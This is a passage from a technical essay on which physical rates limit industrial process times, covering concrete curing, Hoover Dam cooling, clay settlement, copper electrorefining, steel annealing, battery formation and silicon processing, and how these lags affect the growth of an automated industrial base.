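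Saville's argument still partly holds, for example in yield learning, the work of reducing the share of castings that fail inspection. A furnace could run about 240 to 550 casting cycles in two to three years. If a new foundry needed that many trials, each depending on the result of the last, casting time would explain the delay. More probably, much of the time goes on inspecting blades, finding out what went wrong and making new moulds, but Saville gives no breakdown. If the foundry needed 40 rounds, each with three days of casting and four days of other work, learning would take 40 weeks. Ten furnaces trying different settings in the same round might reduce the number of rounds, though no round could take less than three days. The Manhattan Project did this on a much larger scale when it ran three methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work.

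Skills are a constraint today. Saville expects even basic relief from the shortage of American machinists to take three to five years, because people take a long time to learn to work to fine tolerances. The Vanguard USA reports that turbine makers and researchers who met at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2026 also listed shortages of skilled workers in precision casting, coatings and repair. Unlimited robot labour would remove most of this constraint if one robot could learn the job and others could copy its software. The first robot would still have to learn, possibly by practising on real coils and castings and spoiling some.

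The supply of specialised tools is harder to dismiss. To polish more mirrors, Zeiss would need more polishing and measuring machines, which someone has to build first. Suppose the measuring machines took nine months, the mirrors another two and the lithography machine another six. The first additional lithography machine would then arrive after 17 months, however many people worked on it. Later ones would take much less time because the measuring machines would already exist. Such a chain therefore slows the first expansion more than it slows steady growth, when toolmakers can order ahead.

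Two companies hold roughly 80% of the market for single-crystal castings, according to The Business Times, and problems with blades from one of them, Howmet, left Airbus short of engines in 2024. With so few firms, there are few experienced teams to copy. This makes three to seven years a believable forecast for today's suppliers and workforce, but Saville has not shown that physics requires that much time.

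### Finding the rate that controls a step

Some process time remains after queues, permits and idle time are removed. To shorten it, an engineer has to know which physical rate controls it. A practical way to find out is to change the size or temperature of the piece and measure how the process time changes.

The rule that heat takes four times as long to cross twice the thickness can be written as:

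t ≈ d²/α

where d is the distance and α (alpha) is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly a material evens out its temperature. For a material with an α of 10⁻⁶ m²/s, which is typical of brick or concrete, heat needs about a million seconds, or 12 days, to travel a metre. It needs less than three hours for 10 centimetres and under two minutes for one. These are orders of magnitude, since the exact time depends on the shape of the piece and on how even its temperature has to be.

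Making parts thinner shortens heating time. Ten 10-centimetre slabs side by side heat through in under three hours, while a solid block one metre thick takes days. Heating from both faces, or through channels inside the piece, also shortens the distance heat must travel. The drawbacks are more surfaces to finish and more joints, which can leak or break.

Atoms follow the same rule but diffuse much more slowly than heat. Carbon diffuses through steel at 1,000 °C at roughly 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m²/s, so it takes about 14 hours to travel a millimetre. Unlike heat, atoms diffuse much faster as the metal gets hotter, which gives engineers a second way to shorten the step.

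A chemical reaction that proceeds throughout a piece takes the same time whatever the thickness, as long as the temperature is even. Its rate depends on temperature through the Arrhenius equation:

rate ∝ exp(−E/RT)

where E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules have to get over to react, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. For an E of 50 kilojoules per mole, going from 20 °C to 30 °C roughly doubles the rate, and going to 60 °C makes the reaction nearly 12 times as fast. At 1,000 °C, ten more degrees add only about 4%, so processes that are already hot have less to gain from each degree. A catalyst lowers the barrier. Taking 10 kilojoules off it at room temperature makes the reaction more than 50 times as fast.

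Running a reaction hotter can produce the wrong substance, damage the product or ruin the vessel. Many reactions also give off heat. If a thick piece reacts faster than its heat can escape, the middle overheats, so diffusion, now of heat, again limits the speed.

The step that limits a process can change as the process improves. Suppose a part takes 12 hours to heat through and then two hours to react. Heating time scales with the square of thickness, so halving the thickness cuts the total from 14 hours to five, and halving it again cuts it to two and three-quarters. The reaction accounts for two of those hours, so making the part thinner still could save at most 45 minutes, and the engineer should look for a catalyst or a higher temperature.

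When a surface advances through a material, as when a turbine blade solidifies, the process time is the distance the surface travels divided by its speed. A crystal growing from a melt can advance only as fast as the solid carries away the heat that the liquid releases as it freezes. Once the front can't move any faster, the remaining way to raise output is usually to use more surfaces, with more moulds in a furnace, deposition on both sides of a sheet, or several starting points if the product need not be a single crystal.

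This rule also helps to check a quoted time. If a 30-centimetre blade took 48 to 72 hours to solidify, the solidification front would be moving at four to six millimetres an hour. At ten centimetres an hour, solidification would take three hours, and the rest of the cycle would be heating, cooling and handling. Those steps can be shortened in other ways, such as preheating the next mould outside the furnace, so a foundry should measure the front's speed before accepting the whole cycle as fixed.

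When some steps depend on others, shortening a step saves time overall only if it is on the critical path. If one chain of steps takes ten weeks and a parallel chain takes eight, shortening the first by four weeks saves only two, because the second then becomes the critical path. Engineers can sometimes also change the order of work, for example by building sections side by side and testing them before assembly. Mirror polishing is a loop of dependent steps, since the polisher has to measure the surface before deciding where to remove more glass. Predicting more accurately what each pass will remove would reduce the number of rounds, even if each round took as long as before.

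## Concrete curing and foundations

Most factories stand on concrete, which must be strong enough to carry a load before anything goes on top. Builders can load most concrete within a week and some within hours, although people often give the wait as 28 days. Thick blocks take longer because they lose heat slowly. Soft ground can take years because water drains from it slowly.

### How cement hardens

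Ordinary (Portland) cement is a powder made mostly of a calcium silicate called alite. When mixed with water, the alite dissolves, and a compound called calcium silicate hydrate forms between the grains and glues the sand and gravel together. This reaction, called hydration, uses up water, so concrete that dries out too early stops gaining strength. It also gives off heat.

*4D nanoimaging of early age cement hydration* (Shirani, Cuesta et al., 2023) describes five stages of hydration. The cement starts to dissolve in the first minutes, and then very little happens for some hours, which gives a crew time to place the concrete. The reaction speeds up for several more hours and slows down over the next few days. In the last stage, which continues for months or years, water has to diffuse through the material that has already formed. Only 10–20% of the cement has reacted when the reaction rate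 peaks, and researchers disagree on why it then slows down.

Shirani and colleagues used X-rays to watch grains dissolve inside hardening cement paste. Large alite grains lost about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) an hour from their surfaces while the reaction was slowing. At that rate, a grain 20 micrometres across would take about 17 days to disappear, and the real time is longer because the rate keeps falling. Pits in the grains grew by about 41 nanometres an hour during the second day and by about seven during the third and fourth. Cement makers can speed up hardening by grinding the powder finer, but finer powder also releases heat faster.

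### Strength before 28 days

Engineers measure concrete's strength by the pressure that crushes a test piece, in megapascals (MPa). The National Precast Concrete Association, a trade body for makers of factory-cast concrete, gives 28 to 34 MPa at 28 days as a typical American requirement. According to The Constructor, an engineering website, concrete has 16% of its full strength after one day, 40% after three, 65% after seven, 90% after 14 and 99% after 28. These are rules of thumb, and the precast association puts the seven-day figure at 75%.

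Concrete mixes differ widely in how fast they gain strength. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports strength tests on 123 concrete and mortar mixes at ages from one to 28 days. One concrete, with a ratio of water to binder (cement and its substitutes) of 0.25, reached about 15 MPa after one day and 41 MPa after three, which exceeds a typical 28-day requirement. Another, with a ratio of 0.35, reached only 5 MPa and 22 MPa at the same ages. High early strength generally required more cement, which raises cost and carbon emissions. Fly ash and slag, two common substitutes, react more slowly than cement, although several low-emission mixes were very strong by 28 days.

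The 28-day figure is a convention for comparing concretes. The American building code defines strength by the 28-day result unless the contract specifies otherwise, and tests at three or seven days only monitor progress, according to the American Concrete Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The engineer Bryant Mather argued in *How Soon is Soon Enough?* (1976) that even a 24-hour test comes too late, because the concrete is already in place. He recommended making sure that the right ingredients go into the mixer in the right proportions, so that later tests only confirm the result. An automated plant could do this for every batch.

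Builders continue work before the 28-day test. They can usually take the moulds off walls and columns after a day or less, because these parts only have to support their own weight. Floors need props for longer. American safety rules let a crew start putting up a steel frame once the footings reach 75% of their design strength, or sooner if tests show that they can carry the loads.

Besides curing, concrete has to dry before a crew can lay a moisture-sensitive floor covering, and drying can take months for a thick slab. Hydration needs about a quarter of the cement's weight in water, but many mixes contain twice as much so that the concrete flows, and the excess has to evaporate. A factory can avoid this wait by using less water, choosing a coating that tolerates damp, or leaving the floor bare.

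### Temperature and equivalent age

Hydration follows the Arrhenius equation, so warm concrete hardens faster. Engineers use this to estimate strength from a temperature record, in what they call the maturity method. A laboratory first measures how the strength of a particular mix grows at a known temperature. On site, sensors in the concrete record its temperature, and a formula converts each hour into the equivalent time at a reference temperature, often 20 °C:

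equivalent age = t · exp[(E/R)(1/T₀ − 1/T)]

Here t is the time spent at temperature T, and T₀ is the reference temperature, both in kelvin. The National Ready Mixed Concrete Association's guide *Maturity Methods to Estimate Concrete Strength* (2021) gives an activation energy E of 42 kilojoules per mole for ordinary Portland cement, so E/R is 5,052 kelvin. With a reference temperature of 20 °C and concrete at 60 °C, 1/T₀ − 1/T is 0.00041. The exponent is therefore 2.07, and an hour at 60 °C counts as 7.9 hours at 20 °C.

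A precast plant can apply this to a whole heating cycle. Suppose it leaves a part at 20 °C for three hours, warms it to 60 °C over two hours, keeps it there for ten and cools it over three. Those 18 hours add up to an equivalent age of about 100 hours, so the part is about as strong as if it had spent four days at 20 °C.

For ordinary site temperatures, NRMCA also describes a simpler rule that multiplies the temperature in degrees Celsius by time. By either method, a week at 10 °C is equivalent to about two and a half days at 27 °C. The simple rule is inaccurate when concrete gets much hotter. It gives 30 hours for the ten hours at 60 °C, while the Arrhenius formula gives 79.

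The maturity method works for one concrete mix at a time, so changing the ingredients requires new laboratory tests. In field checks for Tennessee's transport department, it predicted strength to within 10%, including for a concrete designed to harden quickly. The US Federal Highway Administration describes it as a way to predict strength up to 14 days. It becomes less reliable after about a week of equivalent age, because concrete that hardens hot often ends up weaker. It is therefore more useful for deciding when to load concrete than for predicting its final strength. Builders use it to decide, for example, when to remove moulds or open a road, according to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Concrete Strength by the Maturity Method*.

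### Faster curing and its costs

Precast plants often heat their parts with steam. They wait two to five hours for the concrete to set, warm it gradually to between 50 and 82 °C, hold it there and let it cool, preferably all within 18 hours, so that they can reuse the moulds the next day. But the heat speeds up hydration, which leaves dense shells around the cement grains and larger pores between them, making the concrete weaker in the long run.

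NRMCA (2020) reports the strength of test cylinders that spent their initial curing period in air at 3, 23 or 38 °C. At 28 days they had 93%, 89% and 78%, respectively, of the strength of cylinders kept moist at 23 °C throughout. Initial curing in air reduced strength by 11% even at 23 °C, so only the further loss of 11 percentage points at 38 °C can be attributed to the higher temperature.

Concrete that gets too hot can also swell and crack, sometimes years after it hardens, through delayed ettringite formation. Ettringite, a mineral that contains sulfate and a lot of water, normally forms in the first hours, while the concrete can still make room for it. Above about 70 °C, it breaks down or never forms. If the hardened concrete later gets wet, ettringite can grow inside it and push it apart. A plant can prevent this by keeping the concrete below 70 °C, and fly ash or slag also reduces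 the risk.

Accelerators are chemicals that speed up the reaction without outside heat. The cheapest, calcium chloride, can roughly double strength at one day, but it corrodes steel, so builders keep it out of most reinforced concrete. Calcium nitrate avoids the corrosion but usually has a weaker effect. Some makers instead add tiny particles of calcium silicate hydrate, which give the reaction products more surfaces to grow on. Accelerated concrete often shrinks more as it dries, and it can end up somewhat weaker in the long term.

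Calcium sulfoaluminate cement hardens much faster than Portland cement because its main hydration product, ettringite, forms within hours. Road and runway crews use it for overnight repairs. It costs several times as much and needs an ore rich in aluminium, usually bauxite. Without a retarder it can set in under half an hour, before a large crew has finished placing it. It also protects steel less well against rust, and a badly proportioned mix can expand and crack.

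Rough times for a thin piece to reach 20 MPa, enough for many light frames, are:

| Method | Time to about 20 MPa | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix at 20 °C | About a week | None |
| Cement-rich mix with little water | One to two days | More cement, heat and shrinkage |
| Cement-rich mix with an accelerator | About a day | More shrinkage, and corrosion if it contains chloride |
| Cement-rich mix with steam | 12 to 18 hours | Heating equipment, lower late strength, delayed ettringite if too hot |
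| Calcium sulfoaluminate cement | Two to four hours | Expensive cement, little time to place it, less protection for steel |

### Thick pours and Hoover Dam

Fast-hardening mixes are a poor choice for thick blocks. Concrete with 350 kilograms of cement per cubic metre heats up by about 50 °C if no heat escapes. If it starts at 20 °C, the middle of the block would then reach 70 °C, which is hot enough for delayed ettringite formation. The block may also crack because the outside cools and shrinks first.

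The Bureau of Reclamation's *Concrete* reports a calculation that Hoover Dam would have taken 125 years to cool if builders had poured it in one piece. The bureau, the federal agency in charge of the project, had contractors build the dam as columns of interlocking blocks, from about 18 metres square at the upstream face to about eight at the downstream face. Crews poured the concrete in five-foot (1.5-metre) layers, each containing one-inch steel pipes. They pumped Colorado River water through the pipes, then water chilled by a refrigeration plant that could make 1,000 tons of ice a day. Once the concrete had cooled and shrunk, they filled the pipes and the gaps between the blocks with grout, a mixture of cement and water.

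The Bureau of Reclamation's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* gives the length of pipe as 582 miles, or about 940 kilometres. Engineering News-Record's *From the Archives* gives 300 miles, and Boulder City Magazine gives 662. The pipes worked by shortening the distance that heat had to travel. Every layer had pipes, so no concrete was more than about 0.8 metres above or below them, a distance that heat crosses in about a week.

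The builders of Hoover Dam could add at most one five-foot layer to a block every 72 hours. A block as tall as the dam, 726 feet, would take just over 14 months at that rate. Pouring actually took almost 24 months, from June 1933 to May 1935, even though crews worked around the clock, so the 72-hour rule accounts for at most about 60% of the time. More cableways and mixing plants might have saved some of the rest, although crews also had to coordinate neighbouring blocks. Cooling mostly overlapped with pouring, but the builders left a vertical slot in the middle of the dam open until cooling ended in March 1935 (Rogers, *Hoover Dam*).

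Few factories need anything so thick. A foundation for a large press might be two metres deep, and heat would take about 12 days to escape from its middle, compared with three days for a one-metre block. Crews can work on top while it cools, but precision machines may have to wait, because concrete shrinks by about three millimetres over ten metres as it cools by 30 °C. Slag in the cement, ice in the mixing water and cooling pipes all help keep the concrete cooler.

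### Soft ground

Clay is full of water. When a builder puts weight on it, the water carries much of the load at first, and the ground sinks as the water slowly squeezes out. Sand lets water through so easily that it settles almost at once, but clay can take decades. The time follows the same square law as heat. For 90% of the settlement it is:

t ≈ 0.85 H²/c

where H is the farthest that water has to travel to get out, and c measures how quickly the clay drains. A typical soft clay might have a c of one square metre a year. If a ten-metre layer can drain at the top and bottom, H is five metres and settlement takes 21 years.

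Builders speed this up by pushing strips of plastic wrapped in filter cloth down through the clay. Water then moves sideways to the nearest strip and up to the surface. With strips a metre apart, the same clay would reach 90% in about eight months. Many clays drain more easily sideways than vertically, so it often happens sooner.

The builder can also pile on extra soil and remove it later. If this temporary load were twice the weight of the finished factory, and settlement were proportional to load, the ground would sink far enough in about two months. Clay actually settles less than proportionally, and too heavy a load can make soft ground slide sideways. Robots could install drains closer together, but pushing drains in disturbs the clay and slows the flow of water, so closer spacing brings diminishing returns.

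An automated industrial base would build on gravel or rock where possible. This is harder for plants that need a port or a river, because the ground there is often soft.

### Avoiding the wait

Piles carry a building's weight through soft soil to firm ground. Steel piles need no curing, and those driven into sand can take load almost immediately. Driving a pile into clay disturbs the soil around it, which may need days or weeks to regain its strength. Screw piles are steel shafts with a spiral plate that lets a machine screw them into the ground. They disturb the soil less than driven piles and suit light buildings and solar farms.

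Precast parts harden elsewhere while crews prepare the site. The National Precast Concrete Association says that a suitable mix can easily reach its required strength one day after casting. The two weeks in Binder's estimate therefore look more like current practice than a physical limit. A yard that casts 100 tonnes a day would hold 1,400 tonnes of hardening concrete with a two-week cure and 100 tonnes with a one-day cure. Precast construction also needs moulds, cranes and heavy transport. Crews still have to grout the joints on site, but fast-setting grout can be ready within a day.

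A steel frame arrives at full strength and only needs bolting together, but steel takes much more energy per tonne to make than concrete. Lighter machines can stand on an ordinary floor slab, or on a steel base that spreads their weight. A machine tool with a stiff bed doesn't rely on the floor to stay straight. The concrete under a forging hammer is harder to replace, because the foundation needs mass to absorb the blows.

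### Days added to a factory build

A single-storey factory usually needs at least two pours, one for the footings and one for the floor. If each takes seven to ten days to reach 75% of its strength, concrete adds two to three weeks to the schedule. A cement-rich mix would cut the total to about four days, and using piles, precast slabs and fast grout would cut it to about one day. Each cast-in-place upper floor adds another wait, which a steel frame with precast floors avoids. Thick machine foundations can take another week or two, and soft clay adds months if the site wasn't prepared in advance.

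The effect on growth is smaller than these figures suggest. In the one-input growth equation, cutting a day from the lag shortens the doubling time by 0.693/(1 + gL) days. For a base that doubles every year with a three-month lag, that is 0.59 days, so saving 20 days of curing would shorten the doubling time by about 12 days. But this assumes that the whole factory sits idle while the concrete cures. If the machines arrive when the floor is ready, only the groundworks and the concrete sit idle. If those two make up a tenth of the factory's payback time, saving 20 days would shorten the doubling time by about one day.

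Even with faster growth, curing would have little effect on the doubling time. If the base doubled every month with a one-month lag, saving 20 days on a tenth of the inputs would shorten the doubling time by somewhat less than a day. Curing matters more in the first expansion, when no sites are ready and no precast parts are in stock. Each factory built then would open up to three weeks late, or months late on soft clay.

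## Reaction, refining and annealing times in metals, chemicals and batteries

Most steps that turn ore into metal or gas into chemicals take hours or less. The slow ones mostly involve heating something thick or growing something evenly. A copper refinery takes 10 to 14 days to grow a set of plates, according to Wassink and Dehkoda's textbook chapter *Electrorefining*. The first charge of a lithium-ion battery has usually taken about ten hours (Chui 2024, *Researchers discover a surprising way to jump-start battery performance*). The other times in the table are round figures for ordinary plants.

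| Step | What controls the time | Time today | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironmaking in a blast furnace | Hot gas reacting with lumps of ore | 6 to 8 hours for ore to descend | Typical practice |
| Steelmaking in an oxygen converter | Oxygen supply and mixing | About 40 minutes a batch | Typical practice |
| Aluminium electrolysis | Electric current through the pot | Workers tap metal every day or two | Typical practice |
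| Copper electrorefining | Copper ions crossing the liquid next to the plate | 10 to 14 days per set of plates | Wassink and Dehkoda |
| Large chemical reactors | Reaction on the catalyst, and removal of heat | Under a second for ethylene, several hours for many plastics | Typical practice |
| Firing porcelain and firebrick | Heat reaching the middle without cracking the piece | Under an hour for thin tiles, one to several days for thick pieces | Typical practice |
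| Annealing steel sheet in coils | Heat crossing the coil | Two to five days | Typical practice |
| Annealing steel sheet as a moving strip | Heat reaching the strip's surface | Five to ten minutes | Typical practice |
| High-temperature anneal of magnetic steel | Heat crossing the coil, and crystal growth | Five to seven days | Typical practice |
| First charge of a lithium-ion cell | Growth of a protective film | About ten hours | Chui |
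| Ageing of a lithium-ion cell | Electrolyte soaking in, and faulty cells slowly losing voltage | Several days to three weeks | Typical practice |

Binder allows three days for making iron and steel. The furnace, converter, casting and rolling times add up to perhaps half a day, so most of those three days would be cooling, storage and waiting between steps.

Aluminium pots are tapped daily, but the metal stays in them for about nine days on average. A pot that runs at 300,000 amperes makes a little over two tonnes a day and holds perhaps 20 tonnes of liquid metal, and Little's law gives the average stay as the second figure divided by the first. A growing industry has to supply that 20 tonnes for every new pot.

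### Copper refining

Smelted copper is about 99.8% pure, which is not good enough for most uses. Refiners cast it into thick plates, called anodes, and hang them in a bath of acid and dissolved copper, opposite thin sheets called cathodes. An electric current dissolves copper from the anodes and deposits it on the cathodes, leaving most of the impurities behind. The speed depends on the current density, measured in amperes per square metre of cathode (A/m²). At 250 A/m², copper builds up by about 0.8 millimetres a day on each face, so an 8-millimetre layer takes ten days.

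The copper itself spends longer than that in the refinery. Wassink and Dehkoda describe refineries that grow two sets of cathodes from each set of anodes, so an anode stays in the bath for 20 to 28 days. On average, a copper atom spends 10 to 14 days in the bath before it dissolves and another five to seven in the cathode before the crew lifts the cathode out, or 15 to 21 days in total.

A higher current would shorten this, but the copper ions have to keep up. Next to the cathode is a thin layer of nearly still liquid, which ions cross mainly by diffusion. The largest current they can sustain is:

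i = 2F·D·c/δ

where F is the Faraday constant (96,485 coulombs per mole), D is the ions' diffusivity, c is the concentration of copper in the bath and δ (delta) is the thickness of the still layer. With a diffusivity of 10⁻⁹ m²/s, 45 grams of copper per litre and a layer 0.15 millimetres thick, the limit is about 900 A/m². Refineries typically run at 200 to 350 A/m², according to Glencore Technology's *Electrorefining of copper* (2026), and some at 400 or more.

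Refiners stay well below the limit because the deposit deteriorates before they reach it. Any bump on the cathode sticks out into the still layer, where ions reach it more easily, so it grows faster than the metal around it. It may become a branching crystal, called a dendrite, that touches the anode and causes a short circuit. Rough copper also traps liquid and sludge. When Gürmen, Orhan and colleagues refined copper at 700 A/m² without additives, crystals were growing along the electric field after eight hours. Refiners add glue, which sticks to the tips of the bumps and slows their growth. At high current, copper sulphate can also crystallise on the anodes and stop them dissolving.

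Moving the liquid faster makes the still layer thinner. Smith, McCawley and colleagues (1979), in *Electrorefining Copper at High Current Densities*, pumped the bath through a narrow channel between the electrodes at the US Bureau of Mines. Their small cell produced copper without holes at more than ten times the ordinary current:

| Current density (A/m²) | Time to grow 8 mm | Speed of the liquid | Silver in the copper (parts per million) | Electricity (kWh per tonne) |
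|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215, ordinary refinery | 12 days | Almost still | 10 | 240 to 290 |
| 1,080 | 2.3 days | 0.6 m/s | 23 | 295 |
| 2,150 | 28 hours | 1.5 m/s | 31 | 430 |
| 2,900 | 21 hours | 1.9 m/s | 40 | 590 |

The growth times follow from the current. The electricity figures exclude pumping and come from separate runs with a cleaner bath and liquid moving at 2 m/s. At each current, a slower flow left holes in the copper. Silver hardly affects copper's conductivity, but copper from the two fastest runs would exceed the usual silver limit of 25 parts per million for top-grade copper. Smith and colleagues did not add chloride, which refineries use to remove dissolved silver, so some of the silver contamination may be avoidable.

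A larger cell with three cathodes was harder to run. Most runs ended when a growth on one cathode caused a short circuit, although by then the copper was nearly always about 7.6 millimetres thick, close to what refineries want. Sulphur rose from a typical 20 parts per million to between 40 and 58. Smith and colleagues judged that the process probably could not compete with ordinary refining on cost. The most encouraging result came at a lower current density of 750 A/m², still three and a half times the ordinary level. There the cell used about as much electricity per tonne as a normal refinery, because the electrodes were closer together and less current was wasted.

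Commercial refineries have sped up more gradually. An older survey, *Electrolytic Copper Refining Tank Room Data*, found that 30 refineries using steady current had an average current density of 231 A/m², and it forecast no further increase for them. *Process Optimization in Copper Electrorefining* (2004) reported 320 to 340 A/m² with better copper than before, achieved through changes in the cells, cathode sheets, additives and flow.

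Some copper refineries now use nozzles to send fresh liquid along the face of each cathode. According to *Economic Benefits of Operating a Copper Electrorefining Tankhouse at High Current Density*, a Chinese plant using this method runs at 420 A/m² and produces 50% more than a conventional plant of the same size limited to 280. Krenn, in *Xiangguang Copper*, puts the conventional maximum at 330 to 350 A/m², which would reduce the gain to between 20% and 27%. She works for Mettop, which sells the equipment. At 420 A/m², an 8-millimetre layer of copper takes six days to deposit. Refineries outside China have mostly stopped getting faster, judging by Moats, Filzwieser and Abel's 2025 survey in *Copper Electrowinning*, which found that current density had stabilised.

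Refiners could also shorten the wait by making the plates thinner, without raising the current. Halving the thickness of both anodes and cathodes would cut the average 15 to 21 days to about eight to ten, with the same output from each tank. Crews would have to cast, hang and strip twice as many plates and remelt more leftover anode. That extra work is expensive with human workers, but much less so with cheap robots.

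### Sheet steel and magnetic steel

Cold rolling makes steel sheet hard and brittle. Annealing makes it easy to shape again by heating it until new, soft crystals replace the distorted ones. At 700 °C or more, the new crystals form in seconds or minutes. But annealing steel in whole coils takes two to five days, because a coil can weigh 20 tonnes and the small gaps between its layers slow the heating.

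When a coil is annealed whole, heat enters mainly through its ends. If the middle is 0.6 metres from each end, heat takes roughly ten hours to reach it, and the coil must then cool before it is exposed to air. In a sheet one millimetre thick, heat reaches the middle in about a fortieth of a second. A continuous annealing line therefore unwinds the coils, welds them end to end and runs the strip through a furnace and a cooling zone in five to ten minutes. At 300 metres a minute, a five-minute trip requires 1.5 kilometres of strip inside the line, so builders run it in tall loops over rollers.

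Such a line can anneal about 4,000 tonnes of steel a day with only 14 tonnes inside it at a time. To match that output with a four-day cycle, coil furnaces would have to hold 16,000 tonnes, which would take about 200 furnaces holding 80 tonnes each. But a small industrial base can add coil furnaces one at a time.

Steelmakers had to change the steel before they could use the fast process for car bodies. In a coil that cools over days, carbon atoms have time to leave the iron crystals and form particles of iron carbide. Fast cooling traps the carbon in the crystals, where it makes the sheet harder to press and can cause marks on its surface. One remedy is to hold the strip at around 400 °C for a few minutes so that the carbide particles can form. Another is to remove nearly all the carbon from the liquid steel under vacuum and add a little titanium or niobium to bind the rest. Steelmakers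 also coil the hot-rolled sheet at a higher temperature, so that nitrogen forms coarse, harmless particles before annealing.

Fast cooling can also produce a mixture of soft and hard crystals, which gives the sheet a combination of strength and ease of pressing that a slowly cooled coil cannot match. Every metre of strip gets nearly the same treatment, whereas the ends of a coil get hotter than its middle.

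Magnetic steel for transformers is still annealed in coils for five to seven days. Makers heat it slowly, so that crystals pointing in the right direction absorb their neighbours, and then hold it at about 1,200 °C in hydrogen to remove sulphur and nitrogen, which would waste energy in the finished core. At that temperature sulphur diffuses through the steel at very roughly 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m²/s, and the sheet is only about 0.27 millimetres thick, so sulphur takes about 15 minutes to get from the middle to the surface. Most of the annealing time therefore comes from heating and cooling the coil and from the deliberately slow rise in temperature.

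Doing this on a moving strip would be harder than it was for car sheet. Steel at 1,200 °C is so soft that it stretches under its own weight, and a strip moving at 10 metres a minute would need 600 metres of furnace for a one-hour hold. A shorter anneal might also leave the crystals less well aligned, so the transformer would waste more power throughout its life.

Some makers of small transformers avoid the long anneal by using a different material. They pour a molten iron alloy onto a cold spinning wheel, where it freezes too fast for crystals to form and becomes a ribbon about 0.025 millimetres thick. The ribbon needs annealing for only an hour or two below 400 °C. It carries less magnetism than crystalline steel, so the core's cross-section has to be about a quarter larger.

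### The first charge of a battery

When a lithium-ion cell charges, lithium ions move from the positive electrode to the negative one. During the first charge, which manufacturers call formation, some of the lithium reacts with the liquid in the cell and forms a film on the negative electrode. Forming the film permanently uses up this lithium, but the film protects the electrode from further reactions that would wear the cell out. Manufacturers generally use a low current for this charge because they expect it to make a stronger film.

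Toyota Research Institute's *Data-driven analysis of battery formation reveals the role of electrode utilization* (2024) describes a test of this belief. Researchers at SLAC and Stanford, with partners including the institute, formed 186 cells in 62 different ways. Using machine learning, they found that the current and temperature settings mattered most. Charging at high current cut the first charge from ten hours to 20 minutes, and the cells lasted 50% longer on average, Chui reports.

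The fast charge used up about 30% of the lithium, compared with 9% for the usual method, and the researchers think this is why the cells lasted longer. A new cell's positive electrode is full of lithium. Losing more of it at the start leaves spare room, so later charges use the electrode over a range that wears it less. Warm formation also improved the cells, but by making a sturdier film.

Other work suggests that fast formation can be safe for the cell. *Predicting the impact of formation protocols on battery lifetime immediately after manufacturing* (2022) reported that cells formed by a fast method lasted about 25% longer than ordinary ones. It also described a quick test for factories, which can't wait for cells to wear out before approving a new method. The electrical resistance of a nearly empty cell takes seconds to measure and correlates with how long the cell will last.

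*Modeling and Estimation of Solid Electrolyte Interphase during Formation in Battery Manufacturing* (2026) simulated formation and found that raising the current about elevenfold shortened the process almost tenfold and made the film a third as thick. That would suggest a smaller loss of lithium, whereas the SLAC experiment found a larger one. The results are not directly comparable, because the SLAC cells charged about three times faster than the simulated cell and also lost lithium in reactions that did not build the film.

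The lost lithium is the main reason for caution. If a cell's capacity fell in proportion, a fast-formed cell would store 23% less than an ordinary one, and a factory would have to make 30% more cells for the same storage. Capacity may fall by less, because an ordinary cell cannot use all of its lithium either. Even so, initial capacity matters much more than a longer life to an industrial base that doubles every few months, because by the time the old cells wear out they are a tiny part of the total.

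With fast charging, a factory would need far fewer racks and connections but about the same total capacity in power electronics, because each cell needs about the same amount of charge either way. So the charging equipment would not shrink thirtyfold. Most of the waiting would also remain, because cells sit for days or weeks after charging while the factory looks for those that slowly lose voltage. Better measurement could shorten this wait, since its length depends on how small a leak the instruments can detect.

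### When scrap cancels the time saved

Heating a reaction also speeds up unwanted reactions. Suppose the main reaction has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole and a side reaction has one of 80. Going from 80 °C to 100 °C makes the main reaction 2.5 times as fast and the side reaction 4.3 times as fast, so waste that was 2% of the product becomes about 3.5%. Higher temperatures can also reduce waste. Ethylene keeps reacting if it stays hot, so plants get more of it by heating the gas harder for a shorter time, although they then have to clean the furnace tubes more often.

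Thick ceramics crack if the outside gets much hotter than the middle. In a piece ten centimetres thick that warms by 50 °C an hour, the middle is about 17 °C cooler than the outside. A one-centimetre tile could warm a hundred times faster with the same temperature difference, which is why tiles fire in under an hour and large insulators take days. Annealing metal at a higher temperature is faster but grows coarse crystals, and coarse-grained sheet turns rough when pressed. Copper plates grown too quickly trap impurities, as do silicon crystals pulled too quickly from the melt, because the solid grows faster than the impurities can move away.

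All of these result in scrap. A furnace's useful output per day is the number of parts it holds, multiplied by the share that pass inspection and divided by the cycle time in days. If a furnace holds 100 parts for four days and 95 pass, it produces 23.75 good parts per day. If a three-day cycle lowers the number that pass to 75, it produces 25, so cutting the cycle by a quarter raises output by only 5%. If only 71 pass, the gain disappears.

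Counting only furnace time overstates the benefit of the fast cycle, because each failed part also wastes the material and work that went into it. Suppose each part costs $100 before it enters the furnace, and furnace time costs $10 per part per day. A good part then costs $147 with the slow cycle ($140 divided by its 95% pass rate) and $173 with the fast one ($130 divided by its 75% pass rate). The fast cycle is cheaper only if at least 88% of its parts pass, or about 85% if the factory can recover $40 by remelting each failure. If each part cost $10 before the furnace and furnace time cost $100 per part per day, the fast cycle would be cheaper even with 75% passing.

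A shorter step also shortens the lag, so the factor exp(gL) adds less to the cost of the material. In a base that doubles every year, a day's delay costs about 0.2% of the material's value. A shortcut that saves a day but spoils an extra 1% of the material is therefore not worth taking unless it also frees expensive equipment. In a base that doubles every month, a day's delay costs 2.3%.

By this measure, the 15 to 21 days that copper spends in a refinery add 3% to 4% to its cost in a base that doubles yearly, and 41% to 62% in one that doubles monthly. A battery's ten-hour first charge adds about 0.1% with yearly doubling and 1% with monthly doubling, far less than the share of storage capacity the battery might lose if it were charged fast.

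## Silicon from refining to finished chips

A kilogram of purified silicon is enough for about 500 watts of solar panels, or for perhaps four of the 300-millimetre wafers used in the most advanced chip factories. Without waits between steps, the silicon could become a solar panel in about ten days. Turning it into finished chips takes five or six months, most of that time in one factory.

| Stage | Solar panel | Advanced chip |
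|---|---|---|
| Smelting quartz, then making and distilling a silicon compound | One to two days | One to two days |
| Depositing pure silicon on rods | 3 to 3.5 days | 5.5 to 7 days |
| Growing a single crystal, including melting and cooling | Two to three days | Four to five days |
| Slicing and finishing wafers | Under a day | One to two weeks |
| Making solar cells or circuits | Under a day | About four months |
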